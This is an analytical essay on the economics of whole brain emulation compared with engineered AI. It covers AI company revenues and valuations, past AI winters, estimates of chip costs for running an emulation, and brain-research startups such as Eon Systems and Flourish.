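Revenue growth is harder to attribute to a single model. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, customers liked it, and revenue for the quarter rose by almost 50%. The model can't explain all of that growth, because it was on sale only in the quarter's last month, and Bloomberg also credits steep price cuts and a push into AI agents. But the figures do fit a late surge, because OpenAI's sales for the whole quarter amount to $40bn a year, while the company put its annualised revenue at the end of September at about $50bn.

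Growth then stopped. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualised revenue was still about $50bn at the end of November, some 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. The report attributes the stall at least partly to GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. But OpenAI released that model on 17 November, after most of the two flat months had passed. The release may have prevented a recovery, but something else must have started the slowdown, and competition is the obvious candidate.

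Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article about OpenAI's growth problem, reports that on the day GPT-6.2 was released, chief executive Sam Altman said the new models were very smart but that the company had much to do to make them easier to use and work with. Some testers found them nearly useless for complicated work. By one measure of developers' spending on models, the share was 5.9% after this release, compared with 23.9% at the same point after GPT-6. In the claim that better models earn more, "better" therefore has to mean better for customers, which can differ from better at hard problems.

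A new model also has to be better than what rivals offer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's were impressive. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600m between the two quarters. This kind of competition lowers appropriability because customers keep more of the value of each improvement.

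If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, it matters a great deal to OpenAI's investors but much less to the race between engineered AI and emulation, because the money still pays for machine learning. Step 1 therefore holds better for the industry than for any one company in it. The two companies' combined revenue rose from about $18bn in the second quarter to $27bn in the third.

### Before there were products

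Engineered AI did not always pay, and twice its funding collapsed. Historians call these periods AI winters.

Before the first AI winter, most of the money for AI research came from governments. The United States funded research on machine translation, hoping to read Russian documents, until an official committee reported in 1966 that the machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and Britain withdrew most of its support. The American defence research agency also made cuts soon afterwards. The field had almost no sales, so when its sponsors lost faith, it had no other income to replace their funding.

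The second AI winter fits the argument less neatly, because by then AI had paying customers. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had collected by interviewing specialists. One checked customers' orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Other firms sold expensive computers designed to run such programs. The market for these computers collapsed around 1987, partly because ordinary workstations had become good enough. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, since every new rule could conflict with the old ones. Early income had attracted investors, but further spending didn't make the product much more useful, so the cycle of revenue and investment stalled.

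Expert systems were engineered AI but not machine learning, whose own early commercial record is mixed. Banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the 1990s, and in the following decade internet companies used machine learning to filter spam and choose advertisements. Those uses were lucrative, but the attempt to build a general-purpose machine was not, and it depended on outside funding for years.

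DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and its backers included the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400m, when it had no products on sale and was best known for a program that learned to play Atari video games. It kept losing money under Google, including more than £450m in each of 2018 and 2019, and its revenue came from other companies in the same group. Google could afford these losses because its advertising business was very profitable.

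OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders announced $1bn in pledges, but it received only about $130m in donations. Microsoft invested $1bn in 2019, a year before OpenAI began selling access to a language model and three years before it released ChatGPT.

Machine learning doesn't pay at every stage, at least for those trying to build general intelligence. Their returns were flat for most of a decade, and patrons or a parent company funded them through that period. Supporters of brain emulation would like similar backing.

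Machine learning was easier to fund before it had revenue because its early stages were cheap and it produced convincing test results long before it produced sales. All the donations OpenAI ever received would have covered its 2025 research spending for about two and a half days. In 2016, DeepMind's program publicly beat a champion at the board game Go, and by 2020 researchers at OpenAI had shown that language models' errors fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. Backers could use that curve to estimate how much a model would improve with ten times the money.

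This history supports a weaker version of step 1, that machine learning began to earn revenue at about the time it became too expensive for patrons to fund. That is enough for the rest of the argument, which requires only that engineered AI earn revenue when the large investments have to be made.

### What investors in AI are paying for

Investors can value an AI company for what it sells now or for what it might sell later. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, put a price on one such company. It was the first IPO by a major AI laboratory, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a record. According to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised about $81bn and valued the company at $1.5tn. The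 shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, the first day of trading.

Demand was strong. Anthropic enlarged the offering by about 19% and priced it above its planned range, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) (the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars). In terms of the equation, Anthropic sold about 5% of itself and received $1.20 for every dollar of its yearly revenue. Present sales can therefore pay, through K, for far more research than the profit on them could.

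Very little of the $1.5tn price was for Anthropic's current sales. If revenue stayed forever at its latest quarterly rate, about $68bn a year, and the company kept 15% of it as profit (its adjusted margin in that quarter), that profit would be worth about $100bn at a 10% discount rate, or 7% of the price. The company's cash, including the proceeds of the offering, accounts for another 14%. Roughly four-fifths of the price was therefore for growth that hadn't happened yet. Doubling the profit margin would only reduce that share to about 72%.

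Anthropic could still achieve this growth by selling much more of what it already sells. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965bn required revenue of $345bn to $450bn in 2030. If required revenue rises in proportion to valuation, a $1.5tn valuation would require roughly $540bn to $700bn, eight to ten times the present rate. Revenue would have to grow 70 to 80% a year for about four years. That is a lot to ask, but investors can check every quarter whether the company is on course.

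The price alone can't rule out that investors are betting on a small chance of a huge payoff. A 1% chance of $100tn would be worth $1tn, two-thirds of the valuation, and an investor who believed in that chance might hardly care about this year's sales. If most investors thought this way, they would have much the same reason to fund emulation, and step 3 would be in doubt.

Investors' responses to news about sales are more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing much the same final prize, so investors who cared only about that prize should treat them alike. In the autumn of 2026, investors treated them differently. While Anthropic was enlarging its offering, OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30bn to $20bn, and Huxiu reports that it had raised only about $11bn by 6 November. The obvious difference was that Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its costs, while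 OpenAI's covered about half.

This comparison has weaknesses. Investors may think Anthropic is more likely to win the prize, or may have found OpenAI's asking price too high. OpenAI's trouble also began before reports of its flat revenue and continued through its best quarter, so growth was evidently not enough to reassure investors. Still, the pattern fits the claim that investors use a company's current finances to decide how far to believe in a distant prize.

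### If AI shares are in a bubble

Investors may be mistaken, in which case the money going into AI reflects the mood of the market more than the economics of machine learning, and it could vanish. Anthropic went ahead with its offering amid fears of a bubble, and on 4 December the news about OpenAI's revenue helped to push down the shares of its suppliers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, fell 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%. Part of Nvidia's fall was due to a difficult Senate hearing its chief executive had faced the day before. Anthropic's shares barely moved that day and were still 45% above their offer price.

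AI companies' suppliers are also their investors, which adds to the worry. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, and according to Zitron's figures, OpenAI paid it $17.2bn in 2025, half of OpenAI's spending that year. InterCapital reports that Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing, committed another $25bn to buying Anthropic shares. Some of the suppliers' sales are thus their own investment coming back to them. If the suppliers' share prices fall far enough, they will have less to invest, their customers will buy less from them, and sales that looked like independent evidence of demand will shrink.

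But a company's revenue can hold up when its share price falls. A share price is a forecast, and when it falls, K falls. Customers who use a model to write software don't stop needing it because the forecast has changed. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, while its yearly sales nearly doubled between 1999 and 2001. Webvan, an online grocer of the same period, also had customers, but it spent far more than it earned from them and went bankrupt when it could raise no more money.

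Based on the 2026 figures, Anthropic is closer to Amazon's position and OpenAI is closer to Webvan's. If all outside capital stopped, Anthropic could balance its books by cutting about 3% of its spending, while OpenAI would have to cut more than half. Neither would have to make these cuts immediately. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130bn on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last about three years at the $40bn to $45bn a year the company expects to use up.

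A fall in revenue would be much worse, because it would shrink both terms of the equation and leave the companies with bills they can't avoid. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its main computing contracts by value, or about $441bn. If Anthropic's sales fell to half their latest rate, the average yearly payment on all its commitments would exceed its entire revenue.

That would resemble 1987, when the customers themselves left, and it would undo step 1 rather than just reduce the sums in step 4. It had not happened by early December 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue had levelled off at about two and a half times the previous year's level, and Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was 12 times the figure a year earlier.

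## Why an almost finished emulation may be worth little

AI companies sold models for years while they still made many mistakes. According to step 2 of the argument, an emulation company couldn't do the same, because a nearly correct copy of a brain would do almost no paid work.

An emulation has to pass two thresholds before its owner can hire it out at a profit. The fidelity threshold is the accuracy below which it cannot do useful work. The cost threshold is the running cost below which it is cheaper than the person it would replace. One formula contains both:

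hourly profit = (s × q × w) − (n × p)

If there is a fidelity threshold, the share of a job that an emulation can do (q) stays near zero until the model is almost right and then jumps to about 1. From then on, the emulation makes money if n × p / s is less than w, where n is the number of chips it runs on, p is the hourly rent for each chip, s is its speed compared with a person's, and w is the hourly wage for the job.

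### The fidelity threshold

Yudkowsky put the idea most clearly in the 2011 debate, while restating what Hanson had just said. Laboratories around the world would improve their technology gradually, but there would be a "very sharp threshold" in how well the resulting emulation ran. Hanson agreed, and soon added: "If you get it almost right, you just don't have something that works." He compared an almost correct emulation to a signal from aliens, which is only noise until somebody works out the code. Yudkowsky compared it to a phone number, which doesn't partly work when 90% of the digits are right.

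Neither of them offered evidence, and the phone number is a poor model of a brain. Some people can still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery, so brains evidently tolerate some kinds of error very well.

An emulation's errors, though, would often act more like a drug than an injury. A few drinks can leave a surgeon unfit to operate while destroying hardly any neurons. An emulation uses the same equations for every neuron of a given type, so a mistake in them pushes billions of neurons in the same direction at once. Neurons also excite one another, so activity slightly above its proper level can build on itself.

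Income may also have a threshold even if the emulation's behaviour improves smoothly, because most jobs need many abilities at once. A bookkeeper has to read, remember instructions, notice when a figure looks wrong and stay on the task until it is done. Suppose a job needs 20 abilities, and each works in the emulation with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 work is a²⁰, which is 12% when a is 90%, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%, so most of the value comes from the last tenth of the improvement.

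The independence assumption is crude, and the same multiplication applies to engineered AI when it has to do a whole job. But its developers can sell one ability at a time, such as translation, while they work on the rest.

The Berkeley fly model's feeding response is some evidence against a sharp threshold in behaviour, because the model gets this response right well before it can reproduce everything a fly's brain does, though a feeding reflex is far from anything an employer would pay for.

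### Hanson's emulation company up to its first sale

In Hanson's 2008 account, an emulation company begins by buying as much accuracy as it can afford. It aims for an emulation that people can talk to and worries about running costs later. Most companies fail, and the survivors learn what not to try from those failures. Eventually one company produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative.

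At this point the emulation still costs too much to sell. The company looks for ways to simplify the model and checks after each change that the emulation has stayed sane. Hanson expected the first few tenfold savings to come easily and most later gains to be small and hard to find.

Sales begin when running an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession whose members are available to scan. Even then, it might take months or years to satisfy regulators, find the right way to sell the product and persuade employers to reorganise their work around it.

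The company that makes those sales may not be the one that built the first working emulation. Hanson expected fierce competition and many leaks, and thought a third company might be the first to get costs really low. Besides waiting a long time, investors therefore risk funding years of losses only for a rival to collect the income.

Yudkowsky doubted the cost-cutting stage. Someone might copy a bird without understanding flight, he commented, but making the copy hundreds or thousands of times more efficient without that understanding is a much stronger claim. He thought anyone who could do this with an emulation could probably also upgrade the emulated mind. He also thought the process was unethical, because a failed shortcut might leave a person insane. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, and that he saw nothing obviously wrong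 with experimenting on an emulation that had volunteered.

Hanson's answer about excess detail is reasonable, but nobody knows how much excess there would be. Emulation's main attraction is that it doesn't require a theory of how neurons produce thought. If engineers need that theory to make the emulation affordable, the attraction lasts only until the first demonstration.

### What an hour of emulated work would cost

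Schons estimates that running a human brain model would take about 20,000 graphics chips, even with the simplest possible neurons, mainly because of memory. The chips need quick access to the strength of every connection, whether or not the connection is in use. Schons estimates that this requires 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for such estimates, holds 80 gigabytes, so memory alone would require 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Learning could roughly double the memory requirement, because the model would also have to record each connection's recent activity. Leaving out the weakest connections would reduce the requirement.

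The arithmetic could raise the number of chips needed. Schons's estimate is about 10 billion billion operations a second, and an H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, which implies 150,000 chips. That assumes the model updates every connection at every time step. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second on average, so a program can avoid most of the arithmetic by updating a connection only when a signal reaches it, though it would still need the same amount of memory.

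The chips also have to exchange signals constantly. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an early report on the Fudan model, found that memory access and communication between chips limited the model's speed more than arithmetic did. The model's 120-fold slowdown occurred when its neurons fired about 30 times a second. When they fired seven times a second, the slowdown was 65-fold. Nobody has yet run a model of that size in real time, so 20,000 chips may be an optimistic estimate.

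The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53. The table gives the cost of one hour of emulated work at natural speed.

| Chips needed | At $2.35 per chip-hour | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
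| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $23,500 | $27,400 | $35,300 |
| 20,000 | $47,000 | $54,800 | $70,600 |
| 40,000 | $94,000 | $109,600 | $141,200 |

At $54,800 an hour, an emulation that worked 2,000 hours a year would cost $110m. A few fund managers and athletes earn that much, but they would be hard to recruit because the procedure requires them to die first. For the emulation to compete with someone who costs $100 an hour, its cost would have to fall about 550-fold, which means renting an H100's worth of computing for half a cent an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical price around the start of 2026, the emulation would have cost $40,000 an hour and needed a 400-fold reduction. The required reduction has grown over the past year because AI companies want the same chips and can pay more for them.

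Running the emulation faster would reduce the cost per hour of work. Memory determines the number of chips, so if the same 20,000 chips could run the model at five times natural speed, an hour of work would cost about $11,000. But a model that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds would then have to finish each step, including all the messages between chips, in 0.02 milliseconds.

Computing gets cheaper over time. A 550-fold fall in cost takes slightly more than nine halvings, or about 18 years if the cost halves every two years and 27 if it halves every three. Schons roughly estimates that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, give or take decades. By 2048, today's $54,800 would fall to about $27 on the faster schedule and $340 on the slower one. The first accurate emulation might therefore be cheap enough to hire out immediately, or its owners might have to wait years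 for cheaper chips.

In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that the size of the economic shock would depend on which technology was ready last. If computing were already cheap, the first company to succeed could run a great many copies at once. If computing were still expensive, the company would have a working emulation without "this huge economic power". He added that if scanning came last, a large consortium could form to pay for it once the price had fallen far enough. Modelling would be more disruptive as the last step, because nobody could predict when it would succeed. That is also the worst case for investors, who can plan around a scanner that gets cheaper every year but can't easily plan around a missing discovery about neurons.

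### Five incomplete emulations and what they would sell for

Whether step 2 is right depends on the unfinished emulation's defects. Some would make it worthless, but others might leave it with a few customers.

A perfect emulation of the worm *C. elegans* would pass both thresholds, since it would behave exactly like a worm and cost almost nothing to run. But it would earn nothing, because worms do no work that people pay for. Biologists might use it to plan experiments, but it would save them little, because real worms live on bacteria and grow up in about three days. It would be worth most to investors, as the first solid evidence that the method works at all. It would still be weak evidence that the method would work for people, because many of the worm's neurons communicate without the sharp electrical spikes that human neurons rely on. A perfect emulation of a fly or mouse would be a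 better test, but it couldn't do paid work either.

The Fudan model has the opposite problem: it is large enough to emulate a person, but it does not emulate anyone in particular. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) describe building it from scans of one co-author's brain. They divided his brain into 23,863 small cubes, averaging 3.6 million neurons each. From the scans, they estimated how likely a neuron in one cube was to connect to a neuron in another, then generated the individual connections at random to match those probabilities. If the co-author's memory of his first school depends on which neurons connect to which, the model almost certainly does not contain it.

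The model did succeed at one task, predicting how pleasant the author found 30 pictures. He looked at the pictures in a scanner and rated each one. A formula trained on his own brain activity then predicted his ratings from the model's activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. But the model has no eyes, so the researchers worked out the input to its visual area from the recording of his brain while he looked at the pictures. The model could therefore rate a picture only after the author had seen it, and by then a customer could get the rating by asking him.

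The model's size added little to this kind of result. Lu and colleagues first fitted a version with 200 million neurons to the scanner data, then found that much larger versions with the same settings gave very similar signals. Anyone who wanted to predict brain scans could buy the small version, which has about 1/430 as many neurons as the full model. Simulating an hour of brain activity on the full model would have taken between 0.9 and 1.7 million chip-hours. Even at ten cents per chip-hour on old chips, that would cost $90,000 to $170,000, and the simulated brain can't answer a question. The model's designers offer it as a platform for testing hypotheses about the brain, which is a more realistic use.

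Suppose researchers got the wiring and the neurons right but had to combine data from many people. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic composites of this kind, because no single brain will supply enough data. Such an emulation might be healthy and alert but have no profession. A pattern pooled from 100 accountants wouldn't contain accountancy, because each accountant stores it in different connections. Hanson's company planned to sell copies of trained people, so it couldn't make its first sale with this emulation.

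If the generic brain could learn, its owners could educate it. At $54,800 an hour, running it around the clock at natural speed would cost $480m a year, or $9.6bn for a 20-year upbringing. That is about half of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, and the owners would pay it only once, since they could copy the educated brain as often as they liked. A buyer might pay something for that opportunity, but would also face up to 20 more years without income while engineered AI kept improving.

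An emulation that kept a person's skills but couldn't learn would be easier to sell than it might seem. It would resemble patients with severe amnesia, some of whom can hold an intelligent conversation but forget it within minutes, and few of whom could keep an office job. But language models' weights don't normally change while customers use them either. The models can still use the earlier part of a conversation because it stays in their input.

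The owners of a non-learning emulation could use a similar trick. They could save a copy of a well-rested radiologist and, for each scan, start a fresh copy, write down its answer and switch it off. For work that takes a few minutes, the inability to form lasting memories might hardly matter, provided the emulation could keep a thought in mind for that long. Running it for five minutes would cost about $4,600 at present prices. If a hospital would pay $50 for the opinion, the cost would have to fall about 90-fold, compared with 550-fold to replace someone paid $100 an hour.

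Slightly wrong learning rules could be worse than none. The emulation might do well in an interview and for its first week, then gradually become forgetful, obsessive or strange. If it strengthened its connections by 0.1% too much each day, they would be 44% too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that bring their activity back to normal. An emulation that included them might correct itself, but researchers would have to get those mechanisms right as well.

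A buyer couldn't detect this fault without a long trial, so a careful buyer would pay only for the length of time the emulation had already proved reliable. If that were a month, the owners could reload the original every month and sell it for work that doesn't require remembering anything for longer than that. That might be a decent business, but nobody could offer ten years of reliable service until somebody had run an emulation for ten years, or had run it fast enough to complete ten simulated years in less time.

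### Whether a poor emulation would find buyers anyway

Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, a short page on a personal wiki, raises an objection to the 2011 exchange. People usually make a bad version of something before they make a good one, so why would emulation be different? An audience member had made a similar point about AI during the debate, saying that inventors have economic and social reasons to release imperfect products along the way. Yudkowsky answered with a joke about keeping his own institute's insights private.

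The objection is right about most technologies, because a bad product can find buyers if it does at least one thing better than whatever they already have. The first hand-held mobile phones were heavy and expensive, and their batteries ran down after about half an hour of talking, but they sold because no other telephone worked in the street. A bad emulation of a worker competes with human workers, who are sane, available and about 550 times cheaper. Its owners can copy it and perhaps speed it up, but those advantages are worth nothing until the emulation can do the job.

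A weak language model is in a much better position because it costs so little to run. OpenAI released the small model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and by late 2026 it was far behind the best models. *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026), a price comparison from November, lists it at 54 cents per million tokens of output. A token is a word or part of one, so a 2,000-word summary is about 3,000 tokens and costs less than a fifth of a cent. If the summary is poor, the customer has lost almost nothing and can try again. A person might need three hours to write the same summary, and an emulation working at that speed would cost $164,000.

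Part of that difference arises because weaker language models are usually smaller, so a customer with an easy task can pay less to use one. An inaccurate emulation still has 86 billion neurons and needs nearly as many chips as an accurate one. Its makers could cut the cost by simplifying it, but that would make it even less accurate.

Some customers wouldn't compare an emulation with an employee. Scientists already use partial models. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulated mouse cortex that lets them study how seizures spread. A billionaire who hoped to survive as an emulation might pay $480m a year regardless of what it could earn. But the billionaire would want a more faithful emulation than an employer would, because a generic mind, or one that slowly drifted into somebody else, wouldn't preserve the person. Mourners who would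 settle for a rough likeness of a dead relative can get one far more cheaply from a chatbot trained on old messages.

Investors would also treat near misses on the two thresholds differently. A clearly sane emulation that cost $54,800 an hour would prove that the method worked, and Hanson expected investors to rush in at that point. A cheap emulation that talked nonsense would prove very little.

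For paid work, then, emulation does seem to depart from the usual pattern for most of its development. The most likely exception is the emulated expert who can't learn and is restarted for every task, so sales could begin a little before the project is complete. By then, a company would need a detailed scan of a skilled person's brain, accurate equations for how neurons behave from one moment to the next, and much cheaper computing. The main thing it could postpone is working out how the brain changes with experience.

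## What brain research can sell along the way

A company that can't hire out its unfinished emulation might still sell the brain maps, microscopes, software and models of parts of the brain that it makes during the project. Hospitals, drug companies or AI developers might want some of them. The possibility of selling these by-products is the strongest objection to step 2. Investors already put billions of dollars into brain technology, so money is available, but it is less clear that pursuing it would bring a company any closer to emulation.

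### Brain maps and the tools for making them

The most direct by-product is the connectome, a map of the brain's wiring. The buyers would be neuroscientists, who use such maps to plan experiments and compare brains. In September 2026, a team from Google Research, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog article, the proofreading took 44 person-years. About 60% of the connections still have at least one end on a neuron that nobody has proofread.

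The team then released the map for free, and within days hobbyists had the fly's nervous system playing Minecraft and Doom. Nexithon calls the map a "moat", meaning an asset that keeps rivals out. That seems wrong as long as grant-funded teams keep publishing maps that anyone can download. Scientists value connectomes highly, but a company that makes one can capture almost none of that value as profit.

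A company could instead sell microscopes, tracing software or a mapping service to other laboratories. Better tools would sell better and also bring emulation closer, as the objection requires. But the customers are research groups with limited budgets. Untapped Ventures, a venture capital firm, expects AI to replace human proofreaders and cut the cost of proofreading 1,000-fold. If prices fell equally, customers would have to order 1,000 times as much proofreading to keep revenue level. They would certainly order more, because much of the male fly's map is interesting in comparison with a female's, and such comparisons require many brains. But a thousandfold increase in orders seems unlikely.

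*Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* (Quanta Magazine, 2016) describes a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to map a piece of mouse cortex in the hope of improving machine learning. Nine years of work produced a map of about half a billion connections in the visual cortex. Princeton University (2025) reports that people were still proofreading it. In the meantime, machine learning researchers had built ChatGPT without the map. The programme was good for neuroscience, but it is hard to identify anything it did for AI.

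### A fruit fly in a simulated body

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, is trying to build a business around emulation itself. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that follows a taste to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected the Berkeley model of the fly brain to an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The model's lead developer now works at Eon.

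The program first converts events in the virtual world into signals in particular sensory neurons. Dust, for example, activates the touch neurons of the antennae. The activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses their activity to set the fly's speed and direction or to start grooming or feeding. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

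The brain model controls less of the simulated fly's behavior than the video suggests. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons, and Eon uses only a handful. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers move the legs. Eon's team adapted them from earlier work, and they learned by imitating real flies. The simulated fly has a model of the visual system, but what it sees barely affects what it does. It also can't learn or get hungry.

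The Carboncopies Foundation, a charity that promotes emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body already programmed to walk and groom can make almost any input look like fly behaviour, even random numbers. An obvious check would be to scramble the brain's wiring and see how much worse the fly does, but Eon's account doesn't report such a test.

It is also unclear how accurate the model is. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* gives Eon's figure of 95% for how well the virtual neurons' firing matches that of real ones. Nexithon gives 91% for behaviour. Eon's technical account includes neither figure. It describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, which is much more modest than co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross's description of it as a copy of a biological brain.

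Eon raised $3.5m in a seed round, a startup's first substantial funding, led by the technology company Protocol Labs. If proofreaders cost $100,000 a year each, proofreading the map of the male fly's neurons alone would have cost $4.4m, more than the whole round. Eon's next target is a mouse, which has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and it hopes to reach that target within two years.

Eon Systems doesn't appear to sell anything yet. Its home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, lists Hanson and Sandberg among its advisers and advertises jobs and partnerships but no product. Untapped Ventures, which invested in the seed round, hopes that emulation will lead to new approaches to brain diseases and provide "biological blueprints" for AI. Its announcement also refers to a completed map of a mouse brain with 75 million neurons, but no such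 map exists. If one of Eon's backers can get this wrong, less interested investors will struggle to judge the company's progress.

### Virtual animals for drug companies

A virtual mouse would probably have to be very realistic before a drug company paid for it, because of how drugs work.

A drug acts on particular molecules in and around the brain's cells. In Eon's fly, each neuron just adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, so it has no molecules for a drug to act on. Researchers could weaken certain connections in the model to represent a drug's effect, but then they would be supplying much of the answer the customer wanted to buy. To predict what a new compound does, a model would need the chemistry inside the cells, which is more detail than an emulated person might need to do bookkeeping. A useful virtual mouse could therefore take a long time to build, even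 though a mouse's brain is much smaller than a person's.

A perfect virtual mouse might not be worth much either. Ordinary laboratory mice cost tens of dollars. The expensive problem is that drugs that work in mice often fail in people, and a faithful copy of a mouse would give the same misleading results.

Drug companies can also test drugs without a computer model of a brain. Bexorg, a company in Connecticut, tests them on donated human brains that it keeps partly working after death. Bexorg (2025) announced raising $42.5m. To compete, a virtual human brain would have to predict a drug's effects better or more cheaply than these donated brains do.

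Researchers already find some partial models useful. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one that a group led by Andreas Tolias at Stanford calls a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. The group trained an AI model on recordings from mice, and the model can now predict how the neurons will respond to new images. Scientists can try an experiment on the model before they try it on an animal. By the 2008 roadmap's definitions, the model is a simulation, not an emulation. Making it more accurate mostly takes more recordings, so even a perfect version could leave unknown how the neurons produce their responses.

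### Diagnosis and treatment

Doctors have no blood test for depression. Hemispheric, a company in Tel Aviv, wants to sell them a test based on brain recordings, and it raised $52m in July 2026, about 15 times as much as Eon's seed round. Dina (2026), in *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*, describes how a patient wears a headset for 15 minutes while doing tasks on a phone. The headset takes an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp. A model with 6 billion parameters turns the recording into measurements for a doctor. Hemispheric trained the model on 250,000 hours of recordings from more than 100,000 people. The company's other targets include schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease.

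An EEG sensor picks up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, so Hemispheric's model can't represent them individually. Diagnosing depression doesn't require that detail, and the natural way to improve the model's diagnoses is to collect more recordings from people whose diagnosis is already known. The company could become very successful without needing a connectome.

Before removing the tissue that starts a patient's epileptic seizures, a surgeon could try the operation on a model of that patient's brain and see whether the simulated seizures stop. Researchers in Marseille have been testing this idea with models that divide the brain into a few hundred regions at most. That may be enough detail, since no surgeon can cut out a single neuron, and a stimulating electrode affects thousands at once. A hospital would pay for a better prediction, but it has little reason to pay for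 detail far finer than its instruments can target.

Stanford's new project has more ambitious goals, and its name makes it sound close to emulation. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces ten rounds of experiments, each adding another mental function to a single model of the human brain. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to scenes, then describe them, while researchers record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner and, separately, with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. The project aims to speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders, according to Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026).

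The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that data collection will take five years and that questions remain about whether the model is feasible or would be useful. The scanners average over many thousands of neurons at a time, so even a completely successful model would not be a copy of anybody. The project also isn't evidence of commercial demand, since its backers are the philanthropists Mark and Mary Stevens and Clara Wu Tsai, according to Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a Slovenian news report.

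### Ideas and chips for AI

The largest recent for-profit investment in brain research went to a company that wants to build AI. Flourish raised $500m in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5bn, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Bezos, the founder of Amazon, supplied about a fifth of the money. Flourish plans to have neuroscientists and AI researchers look for the main method the brain uses to learn, then build AI that keeps learning and uses far less electricity than today's models, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, a summary of a WIRED article.

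Flourish raised about 140 times as much as Eon did in its seed round. Current sales can't explain the difference, because Flourish was still developing its technology too. Part of the reason may be that its founder, Rob Williams, knew how to pitch to Bezos. But Flourish also has an easier target. It can stop as soon as it finds one principle that improves AI, which AI companies would be ready to buy, while Eon has to get everything else right as well.

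Other brain projects have moved towards the same customers. The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, developed a chip called SpiNNaker2 that imitates how neurons signal to each other. The startup SpiNNcloud now promotes the chip for energy-efficient AI, and EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reports that the company secured €10m under a European scheme for generative AI. Tolias, who led the work on the mouse digital twin, also wants to use what he learns to design smarter and more efficient AI, according to Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*.

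The founders of The Biological Computing Co., both neurosurgeons, fed information to living neurons in a dish and found that the neurons recognised patterns in it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $25m to offer biological computing as an alternative to silicon chips, another product that doesn't require copying a brain.

### Brain-computer interfaces as a test case

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records signals from the nervous system or sends signals into it, for example to let a paralysed person move a cursor. BCIs share many of emulation's disadvantages, including hard science, experiments that involve brains, and customers who may be years away. BCI companies are not short of money, though, so a dislike of such projects doesn't by itself explain why investors haven't funded emulation.

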